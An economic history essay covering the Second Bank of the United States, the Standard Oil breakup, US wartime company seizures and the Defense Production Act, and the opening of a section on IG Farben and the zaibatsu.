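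At first the pressure worked. Petitions to restore the deposits poured into Congress, and desperate businessmen came to the White House. Jackson told them to go to Nicholas Biddle, who had "all the money". The answer was shrewd because Biddle could end the squeeze whenever he liked. Jackson had warned for years that a private bank could punish the country for opposing it, and merchants who had doubted him were now paying 24 percent for credit. The governor of Pennsylvania, the Bank's home state, withdrew his support for it. In April 1834 the House voted that the Bank "ought not to be rechartered" and that the deposits should stay where they were. Biddle resumed normal lending that summer.

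The threat was also weaker than it looked. Net specie imports rose from $4.4 million to $15.8 million in fiscal year 1834, and banks in New York City and Massachusetts increased their lending as Biddle cut his. Esbitt estimates that the money supply grew during 1834 and describes the downturn as slight. Biddle lost his allies by frightening people, but he could not do enough damage to make Jackson give in.

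### The successor bank

When its federal charter expired in March 1836, the Bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter, with the same $35 million in capital and many of the same staff. Without the federal deposits, it no longer received a steady supply of other banks' notes to present for payment. Losing the government's business had done more to end the Bank's power than losing its federal charter.

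Biddle turned the bank into something closer to an investment bank. It marketed state bonds in Europe. Its new charter prohibited it from buying commodities, so Biddle bought cotton quietly, using agents and the notes of southern banks. He resigned in 1839, and the bank closed for good in February 1841. Campbell writes that it had lent so much to southern plantation banks that, while winding up, it became one of the largest owners of plantations and enslaved people in Mississippi.

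Hammond observes that the failure made Jackson seem right all along. But it is poor evidence about the earlier Bank, because by then the institution had lost its public duties and was speculating in ways that Biddle had avoided in the 1820s.

### Did Jackson cause the Panic of 1837?

Between 1832 and 1836 wholesale prices rose by about 50 percent. In May 1837 banks across the country stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver coin, and most did not resume for about a year. A longer depression followed from 1839 to 1843. For over a century historians blamed Jackson, arguing that he had removed the restraint on the state banks and given them the government's deposits, and that they had then lent wildly until the crash. Hammond, himself a Federal Reserve official, wrote that the deposits were "fuel to the fire" in the state banks.

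Peter Temin's book *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969) tested this account with estimates of the money supply. Let S be the country's stock of specie, r the specie that banks held per dollar of their notes and deposits, and c the specie that the public held per dollar of the same. The money supply M is then

M = S × (1 + c) / (r + c)

Temin found that banks' reserve ratio was the same in 1836 as in 1832. If unrestrained banks had caused the inflation, the ratio should have fallen, because they would have been issuing more notes on the same reserves. The money supply rose 84 percent over those years, from $150 million to $276 million. Specie more than doubled, from $31 million to $73 million, which was more than enough to explain the whole expansion.

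Most of the specie was Mexican silver, and it stayed in the United States because of opium. American merchants had long shipped silver to China to pay for goods. When British traders began selling large amounts of opium there, Chinese merchants needed a way to pay them, so they began accepting claims on London from Americans instead of silver. Americans earned these claims by selling cotton to Britain. Rising American prices would ordinarily have drawn the silver out again to pay for cheaper imports, but British investors were lending the United States enough to cover its trade deficit.

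Sylla, in *The Jacksonian Economy*, a review essay on Temin's book, accepts this explanation of the boom. But Temin's test covers only what the banks did without an effective Bank, so it cannot show what the Bank would have done if Jackson had left it alone. As silver flowed in, Biddle might have presented state banknotes for redemption faster and forced up the banks' reserve ratio, r. Esbitt makes a similar point and concludes that nobody can realistically estimate how much the money supply would have grown with the Bank in place.

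Later evidence supports part of the older view. *Rethinking the Jacksonian Economy* (Knodell 2006) concludes from state banks' balance sheets that removing the Bank magnified the banking boom. Esbitt found that the pet banks' loans grew by 143 percent between January 1835 and November 1836, against 48 percent for all banks, though some of this gap may only reflect additions to the list of pet banks in 1836. On the day of the removal order in 1833, the Treasury had urged the pet banks to use the deposits to lend more.

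Temin blamed the panic itself on the Bank of England, which tightened credit from mid-1836 to protect its gold. Cotton prices fell, trading firms failed, and the banks that had lent to them faced runs. He thought two American measures were too small to matter. One was the Specie Circular of 1836, Jackson's order that buyers of federal land pay in coin. The other was an act of Congress that distributed the federal budget surplus among the states.

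Peter Rousseau later found, in research that Sylla summarizes, that these measures had drained specie from New York, the country's financial center. The city's banks held $5.9 million in specie in August 1836 but only $1.5 million in May 1837, just before they stopped payment. The main shock probably came from Britain, as Esbitt also concludes, but it hit banks that federal policy had left with very little coin. Jackson therefore bears some of the blame for the panic of 1837, though more for how his government moved its money in 1836 than for the veto. He bears even less responsibility for the depression after 1839, which John Wallis traces to frontier states that had borrowed too much. Biddle's new bank was among the firms selling those states' bonds.

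### Nobody took over the restraint

Jackson could move the government's money to other banks, but he had nothing to replace the Bank's check on credit. The pet banks had no duty to restrain other banks and had good reason to lend. In 1835 the Treasury tried to restore part of the check on credit through rules. It refused banknotes under five dollars and required pet banks to make part of many payments in gold if the recipient asked. These rules affected which notes people used, but they did not limit how much a bank could lend. From 1846 the government kept its money in its own vaults, which protected the money but gave the government no control over the banks.

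Stanley Engerman found that the public began to hold more of its money as coin after 1834, before the Panic of 1837, which suggests that trust in banks was already slipping. Using more coin was expensive because a country has to give up goods to obtain it, while paper money costs little more than the printing. Engerman put the extra expense at 0.1 to 0.15 percent of national output a year in the 1840s and 1850s. This small figure leaves out the damage from banking panics, which Sylla says became more frequent after 1837.

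The state banks gained most from the Bank's fall. De Tocqueville, traveling in the United States at the time, noticed that they bought newspapers to stir up feeling against the Bank, and Hammond doubts that Jackson could have won without them. Jackson's sincerest supporters wanted no paper money at all, but by 1837 the country had 788 banks, more than twice as many as when he took office.

Congress did not create another central bank until 1913, after the Panic of 1907. The Federal Reserve Act placed the new system under a board of public officials, most of them presidential appointees, whereas the 1816 charter had let private shareholders elect 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors.

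## The breakup of Standard Oil, 1882–1914

Standard Oil had no federal charter, so a president could not restrain it by blocking a new one, as Andrew Jackson had done with the Second Bank. John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated the company in Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mostly into kerosene for lamps. By the end of the decade it controlled about 90 percent of American refining, and no federal antitrust law yet existed.

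### Railroads, pipelines and purchases

Many companies refined oil in 1870 because a refinery cost little to build. Lamoreaux puts Standard's share at about 4 percent when its rise began, while one of its executives later testified that it was about 10 percent. Refiners tried to limit competition by agreement, but someone always broke the agreement, and Rockefeller dismissed such pacts as "ropes of sand".

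In 1872 the railroads, trying to end a price war among themselves, planned the South Improvement Company with a few large refiners. The refiners would divide their shipments among the railroads in agreed proportions. In return they would get rebates, which were discounts on their own freight, and drawbacks, which were a share of the freight charges on every barrel their competitors shipped. Crude oil producers revolted and forced the plan to be abandoned within months, but while the threat lasted Rockefeller persuaded most of Cleveland's other refiners to sell to him.

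Granitz and Klein (1996) argue in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* that Standard and the railroads continued to help each other. Standard shifted shipments between lines so that each railroad kept its agreed share of the traffic, and the railroads helped Standard acquire refineries. Lamoreaux finds this account persuasive because a firm outside a price-fixing ring usually profits by underselling it. The prospect of higher freight costs explains why so many refiners sold for less than they thought their plants were worth.

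Some historians defend the rebates as a fair discount for large, steady shipments. That might explain part of the discount on Standard's own oil, which Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* traces back to 1868. It cannot explain the drawbacks Standard received on other companies' oil, because those shipments saved the railroads nothing on Standard's freight.

Standard also gained control of the pipelines that carried crude from the fields to the main refining cities. It pumped little crude itself until the 1890s and did not need to, because producers had few other buyers. The government later counted 123 refineries among Standard's acquisitions (McGee 1958, *Predatory Price Cutting*). Standard dismantled at least 75 of them.

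### Ohio wins and the company leaves

Ohio barred corporations from owning one another's stock. In January 1882 Standard Oil's owners got around this ban by transferring the shares of forty corporations, including Standard itself, to nine trustees. The trust had no charter, so no legislature had approved it.

Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to revoke Standard's charter because the company had joined the trust. Marcus Hanna, a Republican party boss, wrote to him that such a suit was "a great mistake" for a man with a political future. Watson persisted and won in March 1892, but the Ohio Supreme Court let the company keep its charter and only ordered it to leave the trust.

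*Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911) describes how the trustees responded. They controlled 84 companies, and the government alleged that they transferred the stock of 64 of these to the other 20, which the same men still ran. In 1897 a later attorney general asked the court to hold Standard in contempt. In 1899 the owners raised the capital of Standard Oil of New Jersey from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its new shares for the stock of the other companies. Ohio had won its case, but it had no authority over the New Jersey corporation that now held this stock.

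### The Sherman Act and its early cases

By then Congress had passed the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section, as transcribed by the National Archives, outlaws "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that is "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States, or with foreign nations". The second section makes it a crime to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of that trade, or to conspire with others to do so. Congress left judges to define "restraint of trade" and "monopolize".

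The government brought only 18 cases under the Sherman Antitrust Act in its first eleven years, several of them against labor unions. One reason was *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (1895). The American Sugar Refining Company had bought four Philadelphia refineries, giving it control of about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining. The Supreme Court refused to undo the purchase. It held that refining was manufacturing, which was a matter for the states, and that Congress could regulate only interstate commerce. According to DocsTeach's *Sherman Antitrust Act*, the ruling seemed to end federal regulation of the trusts.

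Two years later the same Court applied the act to railroads that had agreed on their rates. Separate firms therefore broke the law if they fixed prices together, but merging seemed to be safe. Nearly 160 combinations absorbed about 1,800 firms between 1896 and 1904. Fear of the law was one motive for these mergers, though the price wars of the depressed 1890s probably mattered more.

When an assassin shot President William McKinley in September 1901, shares in recently merged firms fell 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than other shares. Investors evidently expected his successor, Theodore Roosevelt, to enforce the Sherman Act. In 1902 Roosevelt's attorney general sued the Northern Securities Company, a New Jersey holding company that the banker J. P. Morgan and his allies had formed to combine two competing railroads. The Supreme Court ordered the company dissolved in 1904 by five votes to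 four. After the ruling, a state charter no longer protected a holding company from federal law, and Standard Oil was also a New Jersey holding company.

### Reporters, investigators and rivals

Ida Tarbell, a journalist from the Pennsylvania oil region, published a history of Standard Oil in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 and as a book in 1904. She drew much of her evidence from state investigations, which had produced sworn testimony that few people had read. *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* (Leslie, 2012) says that her work informed the government's case in many ways.

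Roosevelt wanted federal investigators who could separate good trusts from bad ones. In 1903 he overcame congressional opposition to creating a Bureau of Corporations, partly by releasing a telegram in which Standard executives lobbied against it. The bureau could investigate companies and publish its findings, but it could not punish them.

In 1905, Kansas oil producers complained that Standard had slashed the price it paid them for crude. The state legislature voted to build a refinery, which the Kansas Supreme Court blocked, and a Kansas congressman got the House to request an investigation by the federal Bureau of Corporations. In 1906 the bureau reported that Standard was still receiving what amounted to secret rebates from railroads, nearly twenty years after Congress had outlawed them. The report helped to pass that year's railroad rate law, the Hepburn Act.

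*Tarring the Trust* (Reksulak and Shughart 2012) traces the case to an alliance of rivals hurt by Rockefeller's "innovative entrepreneurship." Rivals did push for the case, and some wanted higher prices rather than fairer ones. But they were also best placed to know about the secret freight rates, and the bureau did not rely on their word alone.

The government sued in St. Louis on November 15, 1906. It named Standard Oil of New Jersey, some 70 other companies and partnerships, and seven men, including Rockefeller.

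A separate criminal case drew more attention at first. In August 1907 Judge Kenesaw Mountain Landis fined Standard Oil of Indiana, a subsidiary, $29.24 million for accepting illegal freight rates. He imposed the maximum of $20,000 for each of 1,462 carloads. The subsidiary had only $1 million in capital stock, but Landis had set the fine with the parent's wealth in mind. An appeals court overturned the fine in 1908, in part because the parent had not been on trial. A second trial ended in acquittal, so Standard paid nothing.

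### The ruling of 1911

The St. Louis suit produced about 12,000 pages of printed record. Four federal judges ruled for the government in November 1909, and on May 15, 1911, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the breakup.

Standard's lawyers had argued that the companies had never competed, because the same stockholders had owned them all for decades. Putting their stock in a New Jersey corporation in 1899, they said, could therefore not have restrained competition. The judges in St. Louis answered that the arrangement destroyed the "potentiality of competition", and the Supreme Court agreed. It also rejected the argument from *E. C. Knight*, saying that later cases had already done so.

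Chief Justice Edward White used the case to reinterpret the Sherman Act. Read literally, the act prohibits every restraint of trade, and in 1897 the Court had refused to make an exception for reasonable ones. White held that it prohibits only "undue" restraints, and that judges must decide which ones are undue by the "rule of reason". He found that combining so many companies under one owner created a presumption that the owner intended to monopolize, and that Standard's conduct before and after the combination made the presumption conclusive.

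Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Standard had broken the law but objected to the new rule. He pointed out that companies had been asking Congress since the 1890s to add the word "unreasonable" to the act, and that Congress had refused. He thought the Court had now added the word on its own. His reading was closer to the text, but taken literally, the act could have outlawed ordinary partnerships, and no court had ever applied it that way.

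Some later lawyers, most prominently Robert Bork, interpreted the rule of reason as a test of harm to consumers. Lamoreaux rejects this reading because White never tried to measure such harm. Such harm would have been hard to find in kerosene prices, which fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 during the 1870s, as Standard was taking over the industry. Growing supplies of crude probably caused most of the fall, and a competitive industry might have charged even less. Standard's critics objected mainly to its treatment of competitors and its influence in politics, and White likewise asked whether the company had set out to exclude others from the trade.

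### Splitting the company

The justices wrote that the Sherman Act aims "to protect, not to destroy, rights of property", and they did not require anyone to sell anything. The final order, in *United States vs. Standard Oil Company of New Jersey and Others* (U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 1911), prohibited the parent from voting its stock in the subsidiaries or collecting dividends on it, but allowed it to distribute that stock to its own shareholders "ratably", meaning in proportion to their holdings.

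The parent distributed its stock in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, which left 34 independent companies. Someone who owned 1 percent of Standard Oil of New Jersey kept those shares and received 1 percent of the parent's stake in each subsidiary. That shareholder's portion of Standard Oil of New York had a face value of $150,000. The order also banned the obvious ways of recombining the companies, such as new trustees, certificates covering several of them, or agreements on prices and output.

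The St. Louis judges had also barred the companies from interstate commerce until they separated. The Supreme Court lifted this ban because stopping their shipments might have seriously injured the public, and it extended the deadline for separating from 30 days to six months. The government had nobody else to run Standard's refineries and pipelines, but it did not need anyone because the same managers kept running them under this remedy.

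### Did Standard sell below cost?

Many Americans believed that Standard had ruined its rivals by selling below cost in one town and recovering the loss in others, a practice called predatory pricing. Tarbell collected testimony about it. In South Bend, Washington, for instance, Standard's agents told dealers that the next carload of a rival's oil would have to sell at half its cost.

McGee doubted that Standard had driven out rivals by selling below cost, partly because buying them out would have been cheaper. A company with 75 percent of a market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if it cuts the price below cost and they match it, it loses three times as much, assuming equal costs per gallon. The rivals can also shut down and reopen when the price recovers, whereas buying them out brings monopoly profits at once. In the trial record, McGee found fewer than ten small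 dealers whose sale or disappearance seemed connected to local price cuts, and no proof that Standard had driven out a refiner this way.

Leslie replies that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, and that he often let a Standard employee's denial cancel out a witness's testimony. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, reexamined the same record and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing. The dispute matters because the Supreme Court cited McGee in 1986 when it called such schemes rare, and plaintiffs have seldom won predatory pricing cases since.

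Leslie overstates what the Court found in 1911. Leslie quotes "local price cutting at the points where necessary to suppress competition" as the Court's finding, but the phrase comes from its summary of the government's accusations. In his own reasoning, White relied on Standard's purchases of competitors, its control of transport and its division of the country into sales districts.

McGee was probably right that Standard grew by buying its rivals, and he said that this did not acquit the company. But he left the railroad rebates out of his study, which help explain why the rivals sold. He also counted price wars, so he would have missed threats like the one in South Bend if they worked and no price war followed.

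### What the breakup changed

Standard's share of refining was already falling before the breakup, from a peak of 90 to 95 percent around 1879 to below 70 percent by 1911, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. New oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California had given rise to Gulf and Texaco, and Shell was competing too. The combined share of the Standard companies kept falling after the breakup, to roughly half by the early 1920s.

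Critics conclude that the market was already solving the problem. But this competition came partly from government action. Texas had prosecuted Standard's affiliate there under state antitrust law, which helped discourage Standard from buying up the new Texas fields as it had the older ones. Standard also still had two thirds of the country's refining and was far larger than any rival.

Shareholders did very well after the breakup. Between January and October 1912, shares in Standard Oil of New Jersey rose from about $360 to $595, and those in Standard Oil of Indiana rose from $3,500 to $9,500. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the parent, now also owned about a quarter of the parent's former stake in each of the other companies. His fortune had tripled to about $900 million by 1913.

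Motorists were buying more gasoline every year, and the separate companies' accounts showed investors profits that the parent had not disclosed. In *Titan Agonistes*, Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues (2004) tested the usual explanations for Rockefeller's gain and found them deficient. They also found no unusual movement in the share price at the major events of the case, and concluded that investors expected the remedy to fail. That seems likely, at least for the short term, because the shareholders still owned the whole business and the breakup could hurt them only if the separate companies began to compete.

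At first the successor companies hardly competed with one another. Standard's lawyers had argued in 1911 that one group of stockholders had always owned all the companies, and the same group still owned them after the breakup. An owner with equal stakes in two companies gains nothing when one takes a customer from the other. In 1917 the Federal Trade Commission reported that the Standard companies were still keeping to their old sales territories, and it blamed their common ownership.

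But the companies' managers became independent before their owners' interests diverged. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, had developed a way to get about twice as much gasoline from a barrel of crude by heating heavy oil under pressure. The parent company's directors in New York had refused to pay for it because they feared explosions. After the breakup, the Indiana company's board approved the money, and the process went into use in 1913. As the original owners died or sold their shares, the companies began to enter one another's territories, mostly in the 1920s. The breakup therefore reduced Standard's power, but slowly, and new competitors caused much of the decline.

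### The laws of 1914

Reformers worried about the rule of reason because they did not see how a combination in restraint of trade could ever be reasonable. Many companies also wanted to know in advance what the law allowed. Congress had banned corporate contributions to national political campaigns in 1907, after a scandal over insurance companies. In 1914 it passed two laws on competition.

The Clayton Act outlawed specific practices where they might substantially lessen competition, including charging different buyers different prices, making customers agree not to deal with a competitor, and buying a competitor's stock. The ban on buying stock came directly from the experience with holding companies. But it did not cover buying a competitor's plant and equipment, a gap Congress closed only in 1950.

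The Federal Trade Commission Act outlawed "unfair methods of competition" and created a permanent agency to decide what these were. The commission absorbed the Bureau of Corporations and, unlike the bureau, could order a company to stop using such methods.

Lamoreaux thinks this system struck a sensible balance because it let companies grow large through better products but punished them for excluding competitors. But a company could do both, as the big Chicago meatpackers had. They made fresh beef much cheaper by shipping it in refrigerated railroad cars, then fixed prices among themselves. The new commission had to separate the two kinds of conduct case by case, and in the early 1920s the courts dismissed most of its complaints.

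## Wartime seizures of companies in the United States, 1917–1952

The antitrust laws of 1914 restricted what companies could do but left their owners in charge. After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the government began taking over companies, nearly all of which it later returned to their owners.

In most seizures, the president signed an order directing a cabinet secretary to take possession of a company's plants and operate them. In *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes*, Willcox and Landis (1948) describe a flag, a few placards and a few military officials as the main signs of government control during the Second World War. Under most orders, the secretary was to leave the managers in charge as far as possible, and often a company's own president became the government's manager. Existing contracts stayed in force. The owners generally kept any profit, while the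 government covered any loss. Workers lost the right to strike, though they could still quit individually.

The government returned the plants once it no longer feared for production. In *Executive Order 9438*, President Franklin Roosevelt (1944) told his commerce secretary to return a plant within sixty days of finding it as productive as before the dispute.

### Renting the railroads, 1917–1920

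By the end of 1917, loaded freight cars had backed up for miles outside the eastern ports, and federal law barred the railroads from pooling their traffic. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads on December 28 under a clause in a 1916 army funding act and put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge.

Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the government would pay each railroad an annual rent of up to its average operating income over the three years ending in June 1917, and would return its property in as good repair as before. The rents came to about $900 million a year. The owners therefore kept roughly their recent profits without carrying any risk.

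McAdoo took real control, unlike most officials who later ran seized companies. He operated competing lines as a single system. In May 1918 he removed the railroad presidents from control and appointed a federal manager for each line, though he mostly chose the line's own senior officers. He raised wages, and then freight rates by about a quarter, but costs rose faster. The government lost about $1.1 billion over 26 months.

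Some of this loss, which opponents of public ownership emphasized, came from a decision to hold rates down in 1919 while costs kept rising. Within six months of getting their lines back, the private companies obtained freight rate increases of 25 to 40 percent from the federal regulator.

McAdoo wanted five more years of government control, and the railroad unions wanted the government to buy the lines. Congress agreed to neither, and the companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920. The government had also taken over the telephone companies, which it returned seven months before the railroads.

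### Confiscating German patents

Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917, an official called the Alien Property Custodian took over German-owned property in the United States. Amendments in 1918 let him sell it and confiscate German patents. By February 1919 he held property worth more than $500 million. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a German company's property in 1921, according to EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court*.

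The patents mattered because German firms had received 70 percent of all US patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. From 1919 a new body, the Chemical Foundation, licensed them to American firms at below-market rates. Most of the confiscated patents were not licensed. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, count 727 licensed patents out of more than 4,500 confiscated in chemistry. A later study, which the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* summarizes, counts 1,246 out of 4,706.

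Moser and Voena used the episode to test whether access to foreign patents helps or hurts a country's own inventors. Cheap licenses might remove the need to invent alternatives, but firms might also learn from making the foreign products. The study covers 128,953 US patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 classes of chemicals, which the patent office divides into 7,248 narrow subclasses. American firms had licensed German patents in 336 of them. Moser and Voena compared the change in American patenting in those 336 subclasses after 1918 with the change in the others. This comparison removes the effect of anything that helped all the subclasses equally, such as tariffs or better scientific training. In simplified form, their equation is

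P = β × (L × A) + γ × F + s + y + e

P is the number of patents by American inventors in one subclass in one year. L is 1 if American firms licensed at least one German patent in the subclass, and A is 1 for every year after 1918. F is the number of patents by foreign inventors. The term s accounts for lasting differences between subclasses, y accounts for differences between years, and e is the error. β is the effect of licensing.

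The estimated effect was 0.151 extra patents a year, or about 24 percent of the average after 1918. Without the adjustment for foreign patents, the estimate rises to 0.255.

American firms chose which patents to license, so the estimated effect could be too high if they chose fields where demand was already growing. Moser and Voena therefore used the number of patents available for licensing in each subclass to predict where firms took licenses, and the estimated effect was somewhat larger. They also found no increase in the same subclasses in patents by French inventors, who could not get these licenses. The result looks fairly solid, though it measures the number of patents rather than their value.

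The Chemical Foundation had granted most licenses by 1922, but the gains became statistically detectable only in patents granted in 1927 and reached full strength in 1931. Even allowing about three years for the patent office to process an application, American firms needed six to nine years to benefit fully.

According to the histories that Moser and Voena cite, German patents were little help to American firms trying to make German products. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired the German firm Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the government had jailed or deported the German supervisors. BASF, another German firm, had described its process for making ammonia in detail in its patents but left out how to prepare the catalysts, and American firms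 took nearly a decade to replicate it.

Meanwhile the German firms recovered and patented new inventions, even though the United States had seized their earlier patents. Their inventors' US patents in these classes fell from 259 in 1911 to 32 in 1919, but rose to 353 in 1930.

### Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945

During the Second World War, the government seized companies mostly to end labor disputes. Waxman and Weitzman (2020) count more than four dozen such cases in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*. The practice continued briefly after the war. According to the Independent Institute, President Harry Truman seized 28 industrial properties between April 1945 and August 1946, some of them whole industries. Blackman's book on labor disputes lists 71 presidential seizures.

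Montgomery Ward had 78,000 employees and sold goods by mail and in about 600 stores. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. In 1943 he refused to renew a union contract at the main Chicago warehouse or to obey the National War Labor Board, the agency that settled wartime labor disputes. His lawyers argued that the company's main business had nothing to do with the war. But Ward had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce supplies and had repeatedly described itself as essential to the war effort.

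The union struck on April 12, 1944, and on April 25 Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the Chicago properties. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had objected to sending soldiers "to sell women's panties over the counter of a store". Avery would not leave his office, so Attorney General Francis Biddle had two soldiers carry him out. Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the removal on their front pages, and about 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake.

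Avery could still run most of the company by telephone. The government gave the properties back on May 9, after the employees held a union election and returned to work (American Heritage Center, 2018).

The dispute started again in December, when workers struck at Ward's stores in Detroit. Roosevelt sent the Army to take over the company's operations in nine cities. This time the order allowed the Army to pay overdue wage increases out of the company's operating income, according to Willcox and Landis. A federal appeals court upheld the seizure by reading "production" in the wartime statute to include handling and transporting goods. The whole affair, which Time called "a fumbling, inept experiment", ended in October 1945, when the government returned the properties before the Supreme Court could rule.

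### Why the owners got their companies back

Roosevelt wanted Avery to obey the labor board and had no plan to own a chain of stores. In most other cases, too, the government wanted coal, trains or shells rather than the company itself, so it had no use for a seizure once the dispute was over. Congress had written the laws on the assumption that seizures would be temporary. In the Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 statutes since 1916 that authorized seizures. Each restricted the power, usually to a limited period or a defined emergency.

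To keep the companies, the government would also have had to buy them, since the Constitution requires just compensation, and find people to run them. Willcox and Landis thought it "highly impracticable" to replace the whole management of a working company with officials. A seizure therefore depended on the cooperation of the managers who were losing control, and Willcox and Landis pointed out that the plant would have to shut down if most of them refused to follow orders.

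Managers usually cooperated, partly because the terms were so generous, but workers had more to complain about. In May 1948 Truman seized the railroads to stop a strike. He used the same 1916 clause as Wilson, which applied because the United States had not yet signed peace treaties ending the Second World War. The rail unions objected that they had lost the right to strike while the companies kept the revenue. Willcox and Landis called such terms "heads I win, tails you lose" and preferred a 1947 Virginia court ruling on a strikebound ferry that the state had taken over. The court let the state pay the owner a fair rent and keep any profit above that.

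Almost none of these reasons protected the German owners. They had no votes in Congress, and the government was not offering to pay them. They never got back the patents that the Custodian had sold to the Chemical Foundation and that American chemical companies wanted to use, though Congress returned much of their other property under laws of 1923 and 1928.

### The steel mills, 1952

The *Youngstown* case began with a wage dispute during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union called a strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was to start, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer made the company presidents his operating managers, and the order allowed the companies to go on paying dividends. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress did nothing.

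Roosevelt had seized Montgomery Ward under both a wartime statute and his own constitutional powers. Truman could not rely on the statute because Congress had let it lapse. When Congress rewrote labor law in 1947, the House voted by more than three to one against letting the president seize strikebound industries. Truman therefore claimed that his office gave him the power. Waxman and Weitzman found that his lawyers copied much of that argument almost word for word from the Ward briefs.

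On June 2, 1952, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that only Congress could authorize such a seizure. Justice William Douglas added that a seizure requires compensation, and only Congress can raise the money.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. It sorts presidential actions into three categories:

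1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its maximum. He has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president can rely only on his own powers. He acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. If the action goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter.

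Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already provided other procedures and Truman had used none of them. The dissenters pointed out that Jackson himself had defended broad seizure powers as Roosevelt's attorney general. He replied that a judge cannot treat an advocate's claims as authority, "even if the advocate was himself".

The ruling limited the president rather than the government as a whole. All the justices in the majority accepted that Congress could have authorized the seizure. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days.

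### The Defense Production Act

Congress had given Truman a power to take property in the Defense Production Act of 1950, but his lawyers told the Court that its procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let four of the act's original seven titles expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

| Title | What it allowed the president to do | After 1953 |
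|---|---|---|
| I | Put defense orders ahead of a company's other work, and allocate materials | Survived |
| II | Requisition property | Lapsed |
| III | Expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies | Survived |
| IV | Control prices and wages | Lapsed |
| V | Set up procedures for settling labor disputes | Lapsed |
| VI | Restrict consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed |
| VII | Carry out the act, with powers such as surveying industry | Survived |

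Even without Title II, the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces.

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government much of what it had wanted from a seizure while leaving the company with its owners. The president can require any company capable of the work to accept a defense contract and perform it before its other orders. The government pays for the goods and doesn't have to provide managers. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021) reports that the Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year. But the priority power excludes "contracts of employment", so officials cannot use Title I to keep a company's engineers from quitting.

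The government has no such record of using Title I of the Defense Production Act against an unwilling company over how its product may be used, as it threatened to do in its 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Congress has renewed the act more than fifty times, usually with an expiry date. As of August 2026, most of it was due to expire on September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A bill that a House committee had approved 41–0 would extend the act for five years but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

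## Breaking up IG Farben and the zaibatsu, 1945–1957

The US government gave back nearly every American company it seized in wartime. In 1945, its army began taking over companies in Germany and Japan to break them up, under a program the Allies called deconcentration. The best-known targets were the German chemical company IG Farben and the zaibatsu, the family-controlled groups that dominated Japanese industry.

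### One company and four families

Several German chemical companies, including BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, merged in 1925 to form IG Farben. They had already coordinated through cartels, but German law let any member quit a cartel, so each kept its own sales force and name. The merged company was the largest in Germany and the largest chemical company in the world. Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, credits it with 5.8 percent of all patents by German inventors, and up to 16.5 percent in chemistry. By 1937 it had stakes in nearly 400 German firms and nearly 200 abroad, according to *Property control in the U.S.-occupied area of Germany, 1945-1949* (Office of Military Government for Germany, U.S., 1949). No family owned it, and a small block of preferred shares with extra votes protected the managers' control.

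IG Farben made fuel and rubber from German coal, which reduced the country's dependence on imports that a blockade could stop. During the war its workforce, counting subsidiaries, doubled to about 400,000, many of them forced laborers. At Auschwitz it used concentration camp prisoners to build one of its most advanced plants, and thousands of the prisoners died. An IG Farben subsidiary supplied Zyklon B, the pesticide that the SS used to murder more than a million people at Auschwitz and other camps.

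Each zaibatsu was a pyramid in which a family-owned holding company controlled a first tier of operating companies, which controlled a second tier, as *Effects of the Deconcentration Measures in Japan* explains. The four largest were Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, and each had its own bank. FindLaw's *Zaibatsu and "Keiretsu"* reports that Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo together held 22.9 percent of the assets of all Japanese stock companies in 1945. Ericson, in *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families*, puts the families' share of the top holding companies at between 48 percent for Mitsubishi and 100 percent for Yasuda.

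### Why the Allies tied big business to war

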